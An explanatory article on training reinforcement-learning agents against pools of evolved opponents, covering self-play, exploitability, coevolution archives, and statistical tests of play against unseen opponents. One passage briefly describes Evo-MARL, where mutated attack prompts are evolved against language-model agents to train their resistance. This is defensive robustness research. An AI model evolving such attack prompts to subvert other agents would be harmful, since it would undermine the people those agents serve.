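# Training reinforcement-learning agents against evolved pools of adversaries, and how they fare against unseen opponents

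## What it means to train against a pool of opponents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high reward more probable. If the situation includes an opponent, the reward also depends on how that opponent behaves, so training yields a policy that fits that opponent and may fit no other.

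*MARSHAL* (2025), a study of language models that learn by playing games, gives a small example of this narrowness. A model that learned tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert scored 88.0 when moving first, while a model that learned by playing itself scored 75.3. On a simplified version of the card game Hanabi, which neither had practised, the expert-trained model scored only 12.2, while the self-trained model scored 29.8. Results were mixed in a small poker game, where the expert-trained model did worse moving first and better moving second. The Hanabi test changed the game as well as the opponent, but the same worry applies when only the opponent changes.

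One remedy is to train the agent, called the learner from here on, against a pool, which is a stored set of opponent policies. The learner meets many of these opponents and has to cope with all of them using a single policy. The opponents can be written by hand or come from other learning algorithms or an evolutionary process. The goal is coverage, meaning that any opponent the learner meets later resembles one it has already met.

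### Best responses and exploitability

Most of the work is on two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain equals the other's loss. A standard example is rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A policy in this game can be a single move or a mixture, such as playing Rock two-thirds of the time and Paper the rest.

The best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against it, as Paper does against Rock. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third.

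Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that standard. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the value of the game, which is what a player earns when both sides play perfectly, minus what the policy earns against the best response to it, averaged over the two player positions. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. Always playing Rock earns −1 against Paper, so its exploitability is 1. Playing each move at random with probability one-third earns 0 on average against any opponent, so its exploitability is 0.

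Computing exploitability exactly requires going through the whole game tree, which is infeasible in a game like no-limit Texas hold'em, with around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead estimate it by freezing the policy under test. A frozen opponent is part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train an adversary to beat it, and the adversary's winnings are the estimate. This estimate tends to be low, since a better adversary might have won more.

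### Self-play

An agent can also train against itself or its own earlier versions, which is called self-play. This method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and at the video game Dota 2. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play assumes an agent that learns to beat its last version will also get better against all the earlier ones. This assumption can fail in intransitive games, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with Rock moves to Paper, then to Scissors, then back to Rock, beating its previous version each time without ever getting stronger overall.

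An agent's win rate against its training partner can hide a decline in its play against other opponents. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained two agents against each other at a game of claiming tiles on a ten-by-ten grid. After 8,000 games, one of them beat an opponent making random moves 73.5% of the time, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%. It kept winning about half its games against its training partner throughout, because the two had adapted to each other as they trained, so the usual training curve did not show the decline. This was a single run of a small game, but losing about four games in five to random moves is hard to attribute to noise.

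To fix this, Singh substituted the random player as the opponent in a fifth of the training games. The agent's win rate against the random player then averaged 77.1% over ten runs. A little variety can therefore be enough to stop a collapse, but this result doesn't measure performance against unseen opponents, because the random player was now part of the training.

Larger projects keep a full pool of opponents. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the pool for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The main agents played against past versions, which kept them from forgetting what they had learned, and against "exploiter" agents trained to find their weaknesses.

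### A pool of two, then three

Suppose the pool holds Rock and Scissors in equal shares, and the learner tries to maximise its average score, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Rock ties with Rock and beats Scissors, for an average of 0.5. Paper beats Rock and loses to Scissors, for an average of 0. Scissors loses to Rock and ties with Scissors, for an average of −0.5. The learner therefore settles on Rock, which scores well against the pool but loses every time to Paper, an opponent it never met in training.

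If Paper is now added to the pool with an equal share, each pure move wins once, ties once and loses once, so every pure move and every mixture averages 0. The pool is complete, but the average score can no longer be used to choose between strategies. Always playing Rock scores as well as anything else, even though it is still exploitable.

An objective based on the worst opponent in the pool does separate the policies. If the learner plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, it earns p − s against Rock, s − r against Paper and r − p against Scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so the lowest is at most zero, and it equals zero only when r, p and s are all one third.

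| Learner's policy | Average, Rock and Scissors | Worst, Rock and Scissors | Average, all three | Worst, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Paper | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rock two thirds, Paper one third | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.67 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows that the worst-case objective cannot make up for a bad pool. With only Rock and Scissors in the pool, it selects a policy that plays Rock two thirds of the time and Paper one third, which guarantees a third of a point per game on average against either. Against the missing Paper, this policy loses two thirds of a point per game, which is better than losing a whole point but still a large loss. Getting either the pool or the training objective right does not compensate for getting the other wrong.

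Balduzzi and colleagues make the point about contents more generally: an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle the observer has only partly seen. Paper, for example, looks mediocre in a world of Rock and Scissors. They also consider a pool with two copies of Scissors. The second copy adds no new behaviour, so their geometric description of the population ignores it, but it does change a plain average. With Rock, Paper and two Scissors in the pool, Rock averages 0.25 and the learner goes back to playing Rock.

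### Average score and worst score

Training methods in practice fall at various points between these two objectives. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) pick an adversary uniformly at random for each episode, so the learner maximises its average score over the pool while each adversary tries to lower the learner's score. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) object that such an average gives too little weight to the worst case. In both papers, the adversaries disturb the movements of simulated robots.

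They train on the average over the k opponents against which the learner currently does worst. With k = 1 this is the worst case, and with k equal to the size of the pool it is the plain average. They avoid the pure worst case because, if the pool contains an opponent that could never occur, the learner gives up real performance to guard against it. Their example is a helicopter controller whose adversary may set physically impossible conditions. In rock-paper-scissors with the complete pool, k = 2 is enough to select the mixture that plays each move one-third of the time.

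The same choice arises in reporting results. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested five agents against 432 attackers each. The attackers slightly altered what the agent observed and were not opponents in a game, but the same arithmetic applies to opponents. An agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers ranked first by both mean and median, ahead of one that never did. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting either the minimum or the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the attackers, those against which the agent did worst.

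That share can determine which training method scores better. On a simulated walking robot, the paper's own method scored better than an older one when the score counted only the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse when it counted more. A single robustness score therefore means little without knowing what share of the worst attackers it counts.

### Evolving the opponents

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, which here are opponent policies, and searches for better ones by variation and selection. Variation makes new candidates by mutation (a random change to one parent) or crossover (a mix of two). The algorithm gives each candidate a score, called its fitness. For an opponent, the obvious measure of fitness is how badly the learner does against it. Selection keeps the fitter candidates as parents of the next generation. Many versions also keep an archive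 of earlier candidates that can be reused as parents or training opponents.

An archive of opponents preserves good strategies and can also remove the benefit of cycling between them. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if the learner plays Rock, selection fills the population with Paper. When the learner switches to Scissors, selection brings in Rock and Paper dies out. This is the same cycle that occurs in self-play, but with more players. If the pool keeps one opponent for each move, the learner gains nothing by switching.

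MADRID, a method in the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), applies the same loop to simulated football, but evolves game situations rather than opponents. It searches for situations in which a strong football agent plays badly and stores them by the ball's position on a pitch divided into 160 cells. Each round mutates a stored situation, measures how much better a reference policy would have done there than the agent, and archives the mutants with the larger gaps.

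Gradient training, by contrast, calculates how each weight in the network affects the probability of each action, then shifts all the weights together in the direction that raises reward. This requires a differentiable policy. Evolution needs only a score for each candidate, so the opponent can also be a computer program, a list of moves or a piece of text.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of evolutionary methods that estimate a gradient from scores alone, so evolution and gradient-based training are not entirely separate. The method adds random noise v, scaled by σ, to the current parameters μ, records the score f of each noisy copy, and moves μ along the average of v·f(μ + σv)/σ. The copies can run in parallel and need to exchange only their scores. The method requires a great many evaluations. Sarkar and colleagues used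 populations of over a million, while Salimans and colleagues (2017) used at most 1,440. This kind of evolution produces one good solution, the final μ, so filling a pool requires a variant that keeps many.

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) contrasts self-play, which searches for the most robust solution, with quality diversity, which can search for all the ways of beating a given opponent. Quality diversity is a kind of evolutionary search that collects many strong solutions with different behaviour.

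The two sides of a game can learn by different methods, so evolution and gradient training combine easily. In *Evo-MARL* (2025), a team of language-model agents learns to resist evolving attacks through reinforcement learning. Mutation and crossover produce new attack prompts, each prompt's fitness is the damage it does, and the successful prompts seed the next generation. Other methods train every opponent with gradient updates and use selection only to decide which stay in the pool.

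Training against a pool of opponents takes a lot of compute. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained each of n opponents as much as the learner, which multiplied the total compute by n + 1.

### Three kinds of unseen opponent

Whether a pool has done its job shows only against opponents that were not in it, and "unseen" covers very different things.

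A same-source opponent comes from a fresh run of the method that made the training pool. In two of the games in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a single learning algorithm produces both the training and test opponents, with no overlap between the sets. This test detects a learner that has memorised individual opponents, but not one that has learned patterns common to the algorithm's opponents, because the test opponents share those patterns.

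An outside opponent is produced some other way, for example written by a person or trained by a different algorithm. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents to protect the interests of the party they act for, using a single Qwen model as the opponent, and then tested them against Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company. Training cut one agent's leakage of information by 43.4 percentage points against Qwen and by 37.6 points against Claude Haiku, so 86.5% of the gain carried over. This is good evidence that the agent learned more than the quirks of one model, though nobody had trained Claude Haiku to beat this agent.

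Once the learner's training is over, its policy is frozen and a new adversary trains against it until it finds a strategy that works. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning call such a strategy an adversarial policy and the frozen learner its victim. Adversarial policies can beat victims that play very well against other opponents.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the usual order of difficulty among unseen opponents. Suppose the learner that settled on Rock was trained against opponents from a method that produces only Rock and Scissors. Against new opponents from that method, it still scores 0.5 on average. Against an unrelated opponent that picks moves at random, it averages 0. Against an adversary trained to beat it, which learns to play Paper, it loses a point every game.

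A policy's exact best response is always its hardest test, because no other opponent can hold the policy to a lower score. Opponents from outside the training pool's source are a harder test than those from the same source in the sense that they can differ from the pool in ways same-source opponents cannot. They are not always harder to play against, though. An outside opponent that moves at random may be much easier than anything in the pool.

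Timbers and colleagues measured how much more an adversary trained against a particular agent can win than a strong player that wasn't trained against it. They used a deliberately ordinary agent for Leduc poker, a toy version of the game. CFR+, an algorithm that computes near-equilibrium play, beat the agent by 0.72 per game. Adversaries trained against the agent won 4.46 out of a theoretical maximum of 4.78 over the two seats combined, or about 2.2 per game. CFR+ was by far the better poker player in general, but it did not target this agent's mistakes.

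An adversary that fails to win is weaker evidence about an agent's robustness than one that succeeds, because it may have trained badly. Andam and colleagues compared the strongest 5% of attack settings across six defended agents and found little overlap, so settings that break one defence may make another look more robust than it is. They ran 2,328 attackers against each agent, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

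Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one obscure flaw is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, so they suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it wins. Czempin and Gleave did this for their pool-trained agents, counting the training steps an attacker needed before it came out ahead.

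## Coevolution and archives of past opponents, from 1990

In coevolution, an individual's fitness depends on other individuals that are also evolving, so the opposition can get harder as the learner improves. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, applied the idea to a design problem rather than a game, evolving sorting networks against lists of numbers that are hard to sort.

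### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort every list with as few comparators as possible. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every other list, so those are the only lists needed to check it.

A sorting network for three numbers that compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, correctly sorts seven of the eight possible lists of 0s and 1s. It fails on 1, 1, 0, which it turns into 1, 0, 1. A random test list exposes this flaw one time in eight, while an opponent that always supplies 1, 1, 0 exposes it every time.

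Hillis looked for networks that sort 16 numbers. Between 1962 and 1969, human designers had cut the best known network from 65 comparators to 60. His first attempt used ordinary evolution, with a population of 65,536 networks spread over a grid, each mating with near neighbours. Every network began with the same 32 comparators, which most of the best known designs share, so only the rest had to evolve. A network's fitness was the share of randomly chosen lists it sorted, and the better half of the population bred. After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparators.

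Hillis noticed that after the first few generations nearly all the networks passed most of the tests, so the tests barely distinguished between them. The population also tended to settle on one or two designs that could improve only by first getting worse.

He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test lists at one point on the grid, and it scored a point for every list that the network there failed to sort. The network, or "host", scored by sorting them. If a flawed design became common, the lists that broke it became common too, and the design lost its advantage. Runs with a fixed measure of fitness tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, whereas runs with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands. The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 comparators, one more than the human record.

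The evidence for this improvement is thin. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) criticises Hillis for not measuring performance properly, and the comparison does rest on the best network found with and without parasites, with no count of runs or spread of results. Parasites also reduced the computation per generation, which allowed longer runs. But anyone can test a finished 16-input sorting network on all 65,536 lists needed to prove that it sorts correctly, so they don't have to guess how it will do against unseen opponents, as they would in most games.

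### How coevolution goes wrong

Researchers who coevolved robots and game players had no such check, and they often found that both sides kept changing without getting better. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, report that the two populations most often cycled, as in rock-paper-scissors, dropping strategies and later rediscovering them.

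Cycling is possible because populations forget. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) gives the example of a robot that evolves to dodge a pursuer by going left. When the pursuer starts covering the left, the robot evolves to go right and loses its old skill instead of keeping both, so it is helpless when the pursuer switches again. A network of fixed size may not have room for both dodges, so the paper's method, NEAT, starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections as they evolve. In a simulated robot duel, these growing networks evolved much more sophisticated strategies than networks with a fixed structure. An archive of old opponents can penalise forgetting, but it can't help a policy whose network is too small to hold all the skills it needs.

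Populations can also over-specialise without cycling, when selection favours an exploit that works only on a mistake all the current opponents share. Disengagement occurs when one side becomes so strong that it wins every contest. All the winners then have the same fitness, as do all the losers, so there is no basis for choosing parents. In *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), Cartlidge and Bullock address this by making parasites less virulent. A parasite that beats every host no longer gets the highest fitness, so hosts still win sometimes and differ in fitness. This helped in a simple model, and their results on sorting networks suggest it can help on practical problems too.

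### Rosin and Belew's three remedies

Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, proposed three changes to how coevolution scores individuals and chooses their opponents. Competitive fitness sharing changes the value of a win. Beating opponent j earns 1/N<sub>j</sub>, where N<sub>j</sub> is the number of individuals that beat j, and an individual's fitness is the sum over all the opponents it beats. In this example, four learners each play opponents X, Y and Z:

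| Learner | Beats X (N = 3) | Beats Y (N = 3) | Beats Z (N = 1) | Plain wins | Shared fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | 2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |

Ranked by number of wins, learner 4 is the worst of the group and likely to die out, and the only known way to beat Z would be lost with it, but fitness sharing ranks it first. The bonus for beating Z shrinks as more learners can do it. If the next generation has two learners of each type, every N is 2, so the learners that beat only Z drop to 0.5 and the others rise to 1. Fitness sharing therefore keeps rare skills in the population, but mutation or crossover still has to produce a single learner that beats all three opponents.

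Shared sampling reduces the number of games by having each learner play only a small sample of opponents, chosen to expose different weaknesses. The first opponent chosen is the one with the most wins in the previous generation, which in the table is Z, with three. The next is one that does well against learners that beat the first. Z lost to learner 4, so either X or Y can be chosen. Adding the other would reveal nothing new, because learner 4 is the only learner that X and Y beat.

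The hall of fame is an archive of the best individual from every generation. Learners play both current opponents and a sample from the archive, so losing an old skill lowers their fitness. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, report that Rosin also tried shared sampling on the archive and found that a random sample worked just as well. Digital Red Queen, a 2026 system in which language models write the opponents, still uses the idea, evolving each new program against its predecessors.

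There was already a theoretical reason to think a few well-chosen opponents could be enough. *A Competitive Approach to Game Learning* (Rosin and Belew, 1996) uses a teaching set, which is roughly a set of opponents such that any strategy that beats all of them beats everyone. If k opponents suffice, the paper's algorithm solves the game using a number of strategies that is polynomial in k and in the logarithms of the numbers of strategies available to the two players. For a player with a million strategies, that logarithm is about 20. However, the algorithm needs a way to learn a strategy that beats any given set of opponents, and such a strategy doesn't always exist. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no single move beats all three.

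Rosin and Belew tested their methods on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game with a known perfect strategy in which players take objects from heaps. A blog post, *methods for competitive co evolution* (2005), quotes a passage on the Nim runs that appears to come from an earlier version of their work. With well-tuned settings, evolution found perfect play after about 150 million games. For much of that time, the population playing first used strategies with a wrong opening move, which were still hard to beat when most of their other moves were good. A hall of fame built during such a period would hold many skilled players with the same flaw, so a large archive does not guarantee good coverage of possible strategies.

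Lubberts and Miikkulainen measured how much each remedy helped when they coevolved neural networks to play Go on a small board. With all three remedies, it took an average of 7 generations to produce a network that beat gnugo, a free Go program. The average rose to 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing. The hall of fame made the least difference, but there are few past opponents to forget in so few generations, so this result is almost no evidence about its value in a long run.

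They also evolved networks against gnugo alone. These networks took 18 generations to beat it and then stopped improving. In a typical coevolution run, the networks beat gnugo by generation 5, and by about generation 7 they could beat every network that had evolved against gnugo alone. This is an early success against outside opponents, although not strong ones. Gnugo was apparently not designed for such small boards, and people could still beat the networks fairly easily.

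The same experiment included a simple guard against disengagement. Whenever one side fell behind, it received extra points at the start of each game, one at a time, to keep the contest close.

### Better than the past, or better in general

A hall of fame directly rewards beating past opponents, which is not the same as playing well against new ones. Simione and Nolfi distinguish progress against current opponents (local), earlier opponents (historical), and all possible opponents (global).

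They cite a 1998 experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which simulated predators and prey evolved against every member of a hall of fame. The robots got steadily better at beating the archive but were less effective than robots that had evolved without one. One explanation is that current opponents count for less as the archive grows. Another is that the robots overfit, learning to beat a limited range of stored opponents and generalising poorly.

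Scores against current opponents can't show this, as in Singh's tile-claiming game. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament plays the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of every generation, including later ones. Opponents from later generations are unseen, though they descend from ones the learner has met. For G generations, the tournament needs about G² pairings.

Stanley and Miikkulainen proposed the dominance tournament, a measure that takes less computation. The champion of the first generation is the first dominant strategy, and a later champion joins the list only if it beats every strategy already on it. If a population cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors, Rock and then Paper join the list, but Scissors does not, because it loses to Rock. The list stays at two strategies however long the cycle runs, so its length measures only progress that isn't circular.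 The list would make a poor training pool, though, because it leaves out Scissors, the only one of the three that beats Paper.

In *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, Ficici and Pollack (2003) designed an archive that handles this case. Their Nash memory has an active set, whose members form a mixed strategy, and a reserve of older strategies. When the search finds a strategy that beats the active mixture, the method computes a Nash equilibrium over that strategy and all the stored ones. Strategies with a positive probability in the equilibrium become the new active set, and the others go into the reserve, which has a limited size.

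Starting from Rock, the search finds Paper, which replaces Rock in the active set, and Rock moves to the reserve. The search then finds Scissors, which beats Paper. With all three strategies available, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no strategy can beat it. Without the reserve, the method would have only Paper and Scissors to choose from, so it would switch to Scissors and repeat the earlier cycle. The result is a mixture of stored strategies rather than one trained network, so one of them is chosen at random for each game. Policy-space response oracles later applied a similar construction to deep reinforcement learning.

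Simione and Nolfi aim for the highest average score against all possible opponents rather than for an equilibrium. They point out that an equilibrium strategy doesn't necessarily score well. Against an opponent that always plays Rock, for instance, the equilibrium mixture averages 0, while Paper wins every game.

### Holding some opponents back

Simione and Nolfi's generalist algorithm borrows its central idea from machine learning, treating opponents as data and using some for training and the rest to check for overfitting. A population of 80 predators and one of 80 prey take turns evolving, in phases of 100 generations.

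At the start of each phase, the algorithm groups the 80 opponents by their scores against each member of the other population. The best opponent from each of ten groups becomes a training opponent. The algorithm then picks ten learners, one for each training opponent, choosing the learner that does best against it. Every generation, each learner produces a copy with 2% of its genes replaced at random, and the copy replaces the learner if it scores at least as well against the ten training opponents.

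At the end of the phase, the algorithm ranks the ten evolved learners and the 80 originals on their results against all 80 opponents and keeps only the best 80. Suppose a learner averaged 0.5 against everyone before the phase, and afterwards averages 0.8 against the ten training opponents but 0.4 against the other 70. Its overall average falls to 0.45, so the original ranks above it. The actual ranking gives more weight to results against strong opponents, so a learner that can beat them is more likely to survive.

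The algorithm discards these opportunistic changes without keeping an archive of past opponents. But it repeatedly uses the held-out opponents for selection, so they aren't an unbiased test of the final robots.

For that test, Simione and Nolfi ran each of three versions five times for 150,000 generations. The first was the full algorithm. The second, a simplified version, chose training opponents by average score alone and ranked learners without weights. The third, a plain version, scored every learner against all 80 opponents, with none held back. A predator scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for catching its prey sooner, and the prey gets 1 minus that score.

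With the full algorithm, the final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Later robots also did better against opponents they had never met. Predators tested against the last generation of prey were still improving significantly at generation 80,000, and prey tested against the last predators were still improving at generation 120,000. The simplified version made similar long-term progress. The plain version made almost none, with one significant improvement in 28 comparisons, even though its learners faced all 80 current opponents throughout. Facing more of the current population was evidently not enough to prevent cycling.

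A cross-test then brought in opponents from the other versions. Predators from the full algorithm scored higher against prey from the simplified and plain versions than against prey from the full algorithm, whether from the same run or separate runs. The result held with the roles reversed. If the robots had only learned the habits of opponents from their own version, they should have done best against those opponents, so it is more likely that the full algorithm produced stronger predators and prey.

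### Four methods compared

Unlike the earlier studies, *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared the generalist algorithm with a hall of fame, again using predator and prey robots. Nolfi and Pagliuca tested four methods in ten runs each and allowed 75 billion simulation steps per run.

The first, Archive, is a hall of fame from which learners face ten randomly chosen members at a time. MaxSolve\* caps the archive at 25,000 opponents and removes an opponent if another member always does at least as well. Archive\* lets ten separate populations fill one shared archive, to make its contents more varied. The fourth is a revised generalist algorithm, which updates its population every 20 generations. All four use the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues to improve the robots.

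Nolfi and Pagliuca took the best predator and the best prey from the end of each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey. These are the average scores:

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| MaxSolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Of the 40 opponents that each champion met, one came from its own run, nine from other runs of the same method and 30 from other methods. The table therefore mostly shows results against outside opponents, but these were similar by the standards of the field, since they all had the same bodies, arena, type of network and training algorithm. The generalist's lead was statistically significant for both predators and prey. Two of its predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from other methods, and two of its prey did equally well against the other methods'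 predators.

Among the archive methods, keeping opponents varied seems to have mattered more than weeding them out. Archive\* was significantly better than Archive for both predators and prey, whereas MaxSolve\* was not. Nolfi and Pagliuca conclude that Archive\* is also better than MaxSolve\*, but the difference in their cross-tests was not significant by their own threshold.

All four methods made global progress over the long run, including the plain hall of fame, which had done badly in 1998. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the sampling of the archive, the training algorithm and the amount of computation all differed from those used in 1998. The training algorithm may reduce forgetting because it keeps a running average of past updates, which continues to change the robots in ways that worked against earlier opponents. The study also didn't test a method with neither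 an archive nor held-out opponents, so it can't show how much the hall of fame contributed.

The averages also hide large differences between pairings. The standard deviations are around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some champions that usually do well have a specific weakness. One generalist predator is effective against most prey but fails against a prey champion from another run, whose back-and-forth movement makes the predator spin harmlessly on the spot. The prey had never trained against that predator, so it exploited the weakness by chance. Nolfi and Pagliuca did not freeze their champions and evolve new opponents against them, which would have shown how many more weaknesses a deliberate search could find.

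## Measuring play against opponents never met in training, 1995 to 2013

Master tournaments and cross-tests compare players using whatever opponents an experiment has produced. In separate work, researchers studied how well an evolved player would do against opponents in general, and how many it must face for the result to be reliable. Most of this work used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. The usual scoring in these studies gives each player 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but over many rounds two cooperators do far better than two defectors.

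Darwen and Yao (1995), in *On evolving robust strategies for iterated prisoner's dilemma*, coevolved strategies for this game, scoring each one against the rest of its population. A related paper, *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examines whether such strategies work only within their own population or against a wide variety of opponents. Darwen and Yao tested this by playing evolved strategies against large random samples of other strategies. Chong, Tiňo and Yao (2008), in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, credit them as among the first to do this, but point out that nobody knew how close a score against such a sample was to the score against every possible strategy.

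### A score against a stated distribution

Chong and colleagues define a strategy's generalisation performance as its expected score against opponents drawn from a stated probability distribution. If G(i, j) is the score of strategy i against opponent j, and P(j) is the probability of drawing j, this expected score is the sum of P(j)·G(i, j) over all opponents j. If every opponent is equally likely, it is the plain average of i's scores.

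The strategies in their experiments choose each move by looking up the two players' previous moves in a table. With two possible moves, a strategy needs a response to each of four combinations, plus an opening move, which makes 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 strategies. Chong and colleagues also use versions of the game with intermediate levels of cooperation. Three levels give 59,049 strategies and four give about 17 billion, too many for them to play against every one.

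The result depends on whether a strategy is scored by its average payoff per move or by its win rate, the percentage of games in which it earns more than its opponent, with ties counted as losses. In the two-level game, 300 generations of coevolution cut the best strategy's win rate from 52% to 19%, while its average payoff fell only from 3.06 to 2.81.

The cause was a lack of useful opponents. Once everyone in a population cooperates, a strategy that would punish a defector earns the same as one that always cooperates, so selection favors neither. Four of the 32 strategies always cooperate, and the population tended to drift towards these, which can never earn more than their opponent. Although each run had room for thousands of candidates, far more than the 32 strategies in the game, it often ended with a poor one.

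### How many opponents are enough

Suppose a finished strategy has a true average score G, and its average against N independently drawn opponents is Ĝ. The error, D = Ĝ − G, is the average of N deviations, one per opponent, each with mean zero and variance σ². D² is a sum of products of these deviations, divided by N². Products involving two different opponents average zero because the draws are independent. The remaining N terms are the squares of the individual deviations, which average σ² each, so the expected value of D² is Nσ²/N², or σ²/N.

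Chebyshev's inequality converts this into a bound on the probability p that the error is at least e. D² is at least e² with probability p, so its expected value is at least p·e². Therefore p is at most σ²/(Ne²).

The variance σ² is usually unknown, but it has a maximum. For scores that span a range R, it is largest when half the scores are at each end of the range. Every score is then R/2 from the mean, so the variance is R²/4, and the bound becomes:

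P(|Ĝ − G| ≥ e) ≤ R² / (4Ne²)

Win rates run from 0 to 1, so R = 1. To keep the risk of an error of 0.05 or more to 5%, 1/(4N × 0.0025) must be at most 0.05, which requires an N of at least 2,000. Halving the permitted error quadruples the required N to 8,000.

The number of possible strategies doesn't appear in the formula, so 2,000 opponents are enough whether there are 59,049 strategies or 17 billion. But the opponents must be independent draws from the stated distribution, and the strategy must be chosen before the test. If someone tries a thousand strategies on one sample and keeps the highest scorer, its score will probably be too high.

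Testing most strategies takes fewer than 2,000 opponents, because only a strategy that wins exactly half its games has the maximum variance. One that wins 90% of its games has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which reduces the number needed to 720. Since the variance is also unknown, Chong and colleagues estimate it from a separate sample of opponents and add a margin for error in the estimate. In one of their examples, this gave a variance of 1,737 instead of the maximum of 2,500 (on a scale where a win scores 100), lowering the bound by about 30%. Estimating the variance took 10,000 opponents, however, so the reduction is not always worth the extra games.

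Even fewer opponents are needed if the guarantee does not have to hold for every possible distribution of scores. In *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiňo and colleagues (2012) use the fact that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. The number needed is then z²σ²/e², where z is 1.96 for a 5% risk. For an error of 0.05, this gives 385 opponents at the maximum variance and 139 for the strategy that wins 90% of its games.

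The normal approximation has its own error, which shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for strategies that win or lose nearly every game. To keep this error small, they recommend about 2,000 opponents for the three-level game. With the same number of opponents, the margin of error is about 0.022 under the normal approximation, compared with 0.05 in the Chebyshev example.

The Chebyshev bound was also very cautious in practice. With 500 random opponents, it allows an error of 14 percentage points at a 2.5% risk. In the four-level game, win rates estimated from 500 opponents differed from those estimated from 100,000 by only 1.5 points on average.

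To compare two strategies, they play both against the same opponents and test the differences in score. For two strategies with true win rates of 42% and 31%, 400 opponents were enough to show which was better in all ten samples they tried. They advise against deciding by a direct match, because in an intransitive game the winner may be the weaker player overall.

### A sample of strong opponents

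A uniform random sample contains many mediocre opponents, whereas someone entering a tournament would expect to meet good ones. Chong and colleagues therefore built a second test sample that favours strong strategies and needs no human expertise:

1. Draw a large number of strategies at random.
2. Play them all against each other.
3. Keep the one with the highest total payoff.
4. Repeat with new draws until there are 20 test opponents.

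For the four-level game, each draw contained a million strategies, while a whole evolutionary run could produce at most 18,000. A test opponent had therefore outscored far more rivals than the learner had met, and was probably new to the learner. Darwen and Yao had earlier taken their strong opponents from a single large draw, but Chong and colleagues used separate draws because the best strategies from one draw may behave alike and share a weakness.

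Chong, Tiňo and Yao (2009) report in *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning* that the best strategy from ordinary coevolution won 62% of its games against random opponents but only 31% against strong ones, averaged over 30 runs.

This second figure is based on only 20 strong opponents, so it measures play against those 20 much better than play against strong opponents in general. For a sample of 20, the Chebyshev bound at a 5% risk allows an error of 50 percentage points. Averaging over 30 runs reduces the effect of chance in the evolution but not in the choice of the 20 opponents.

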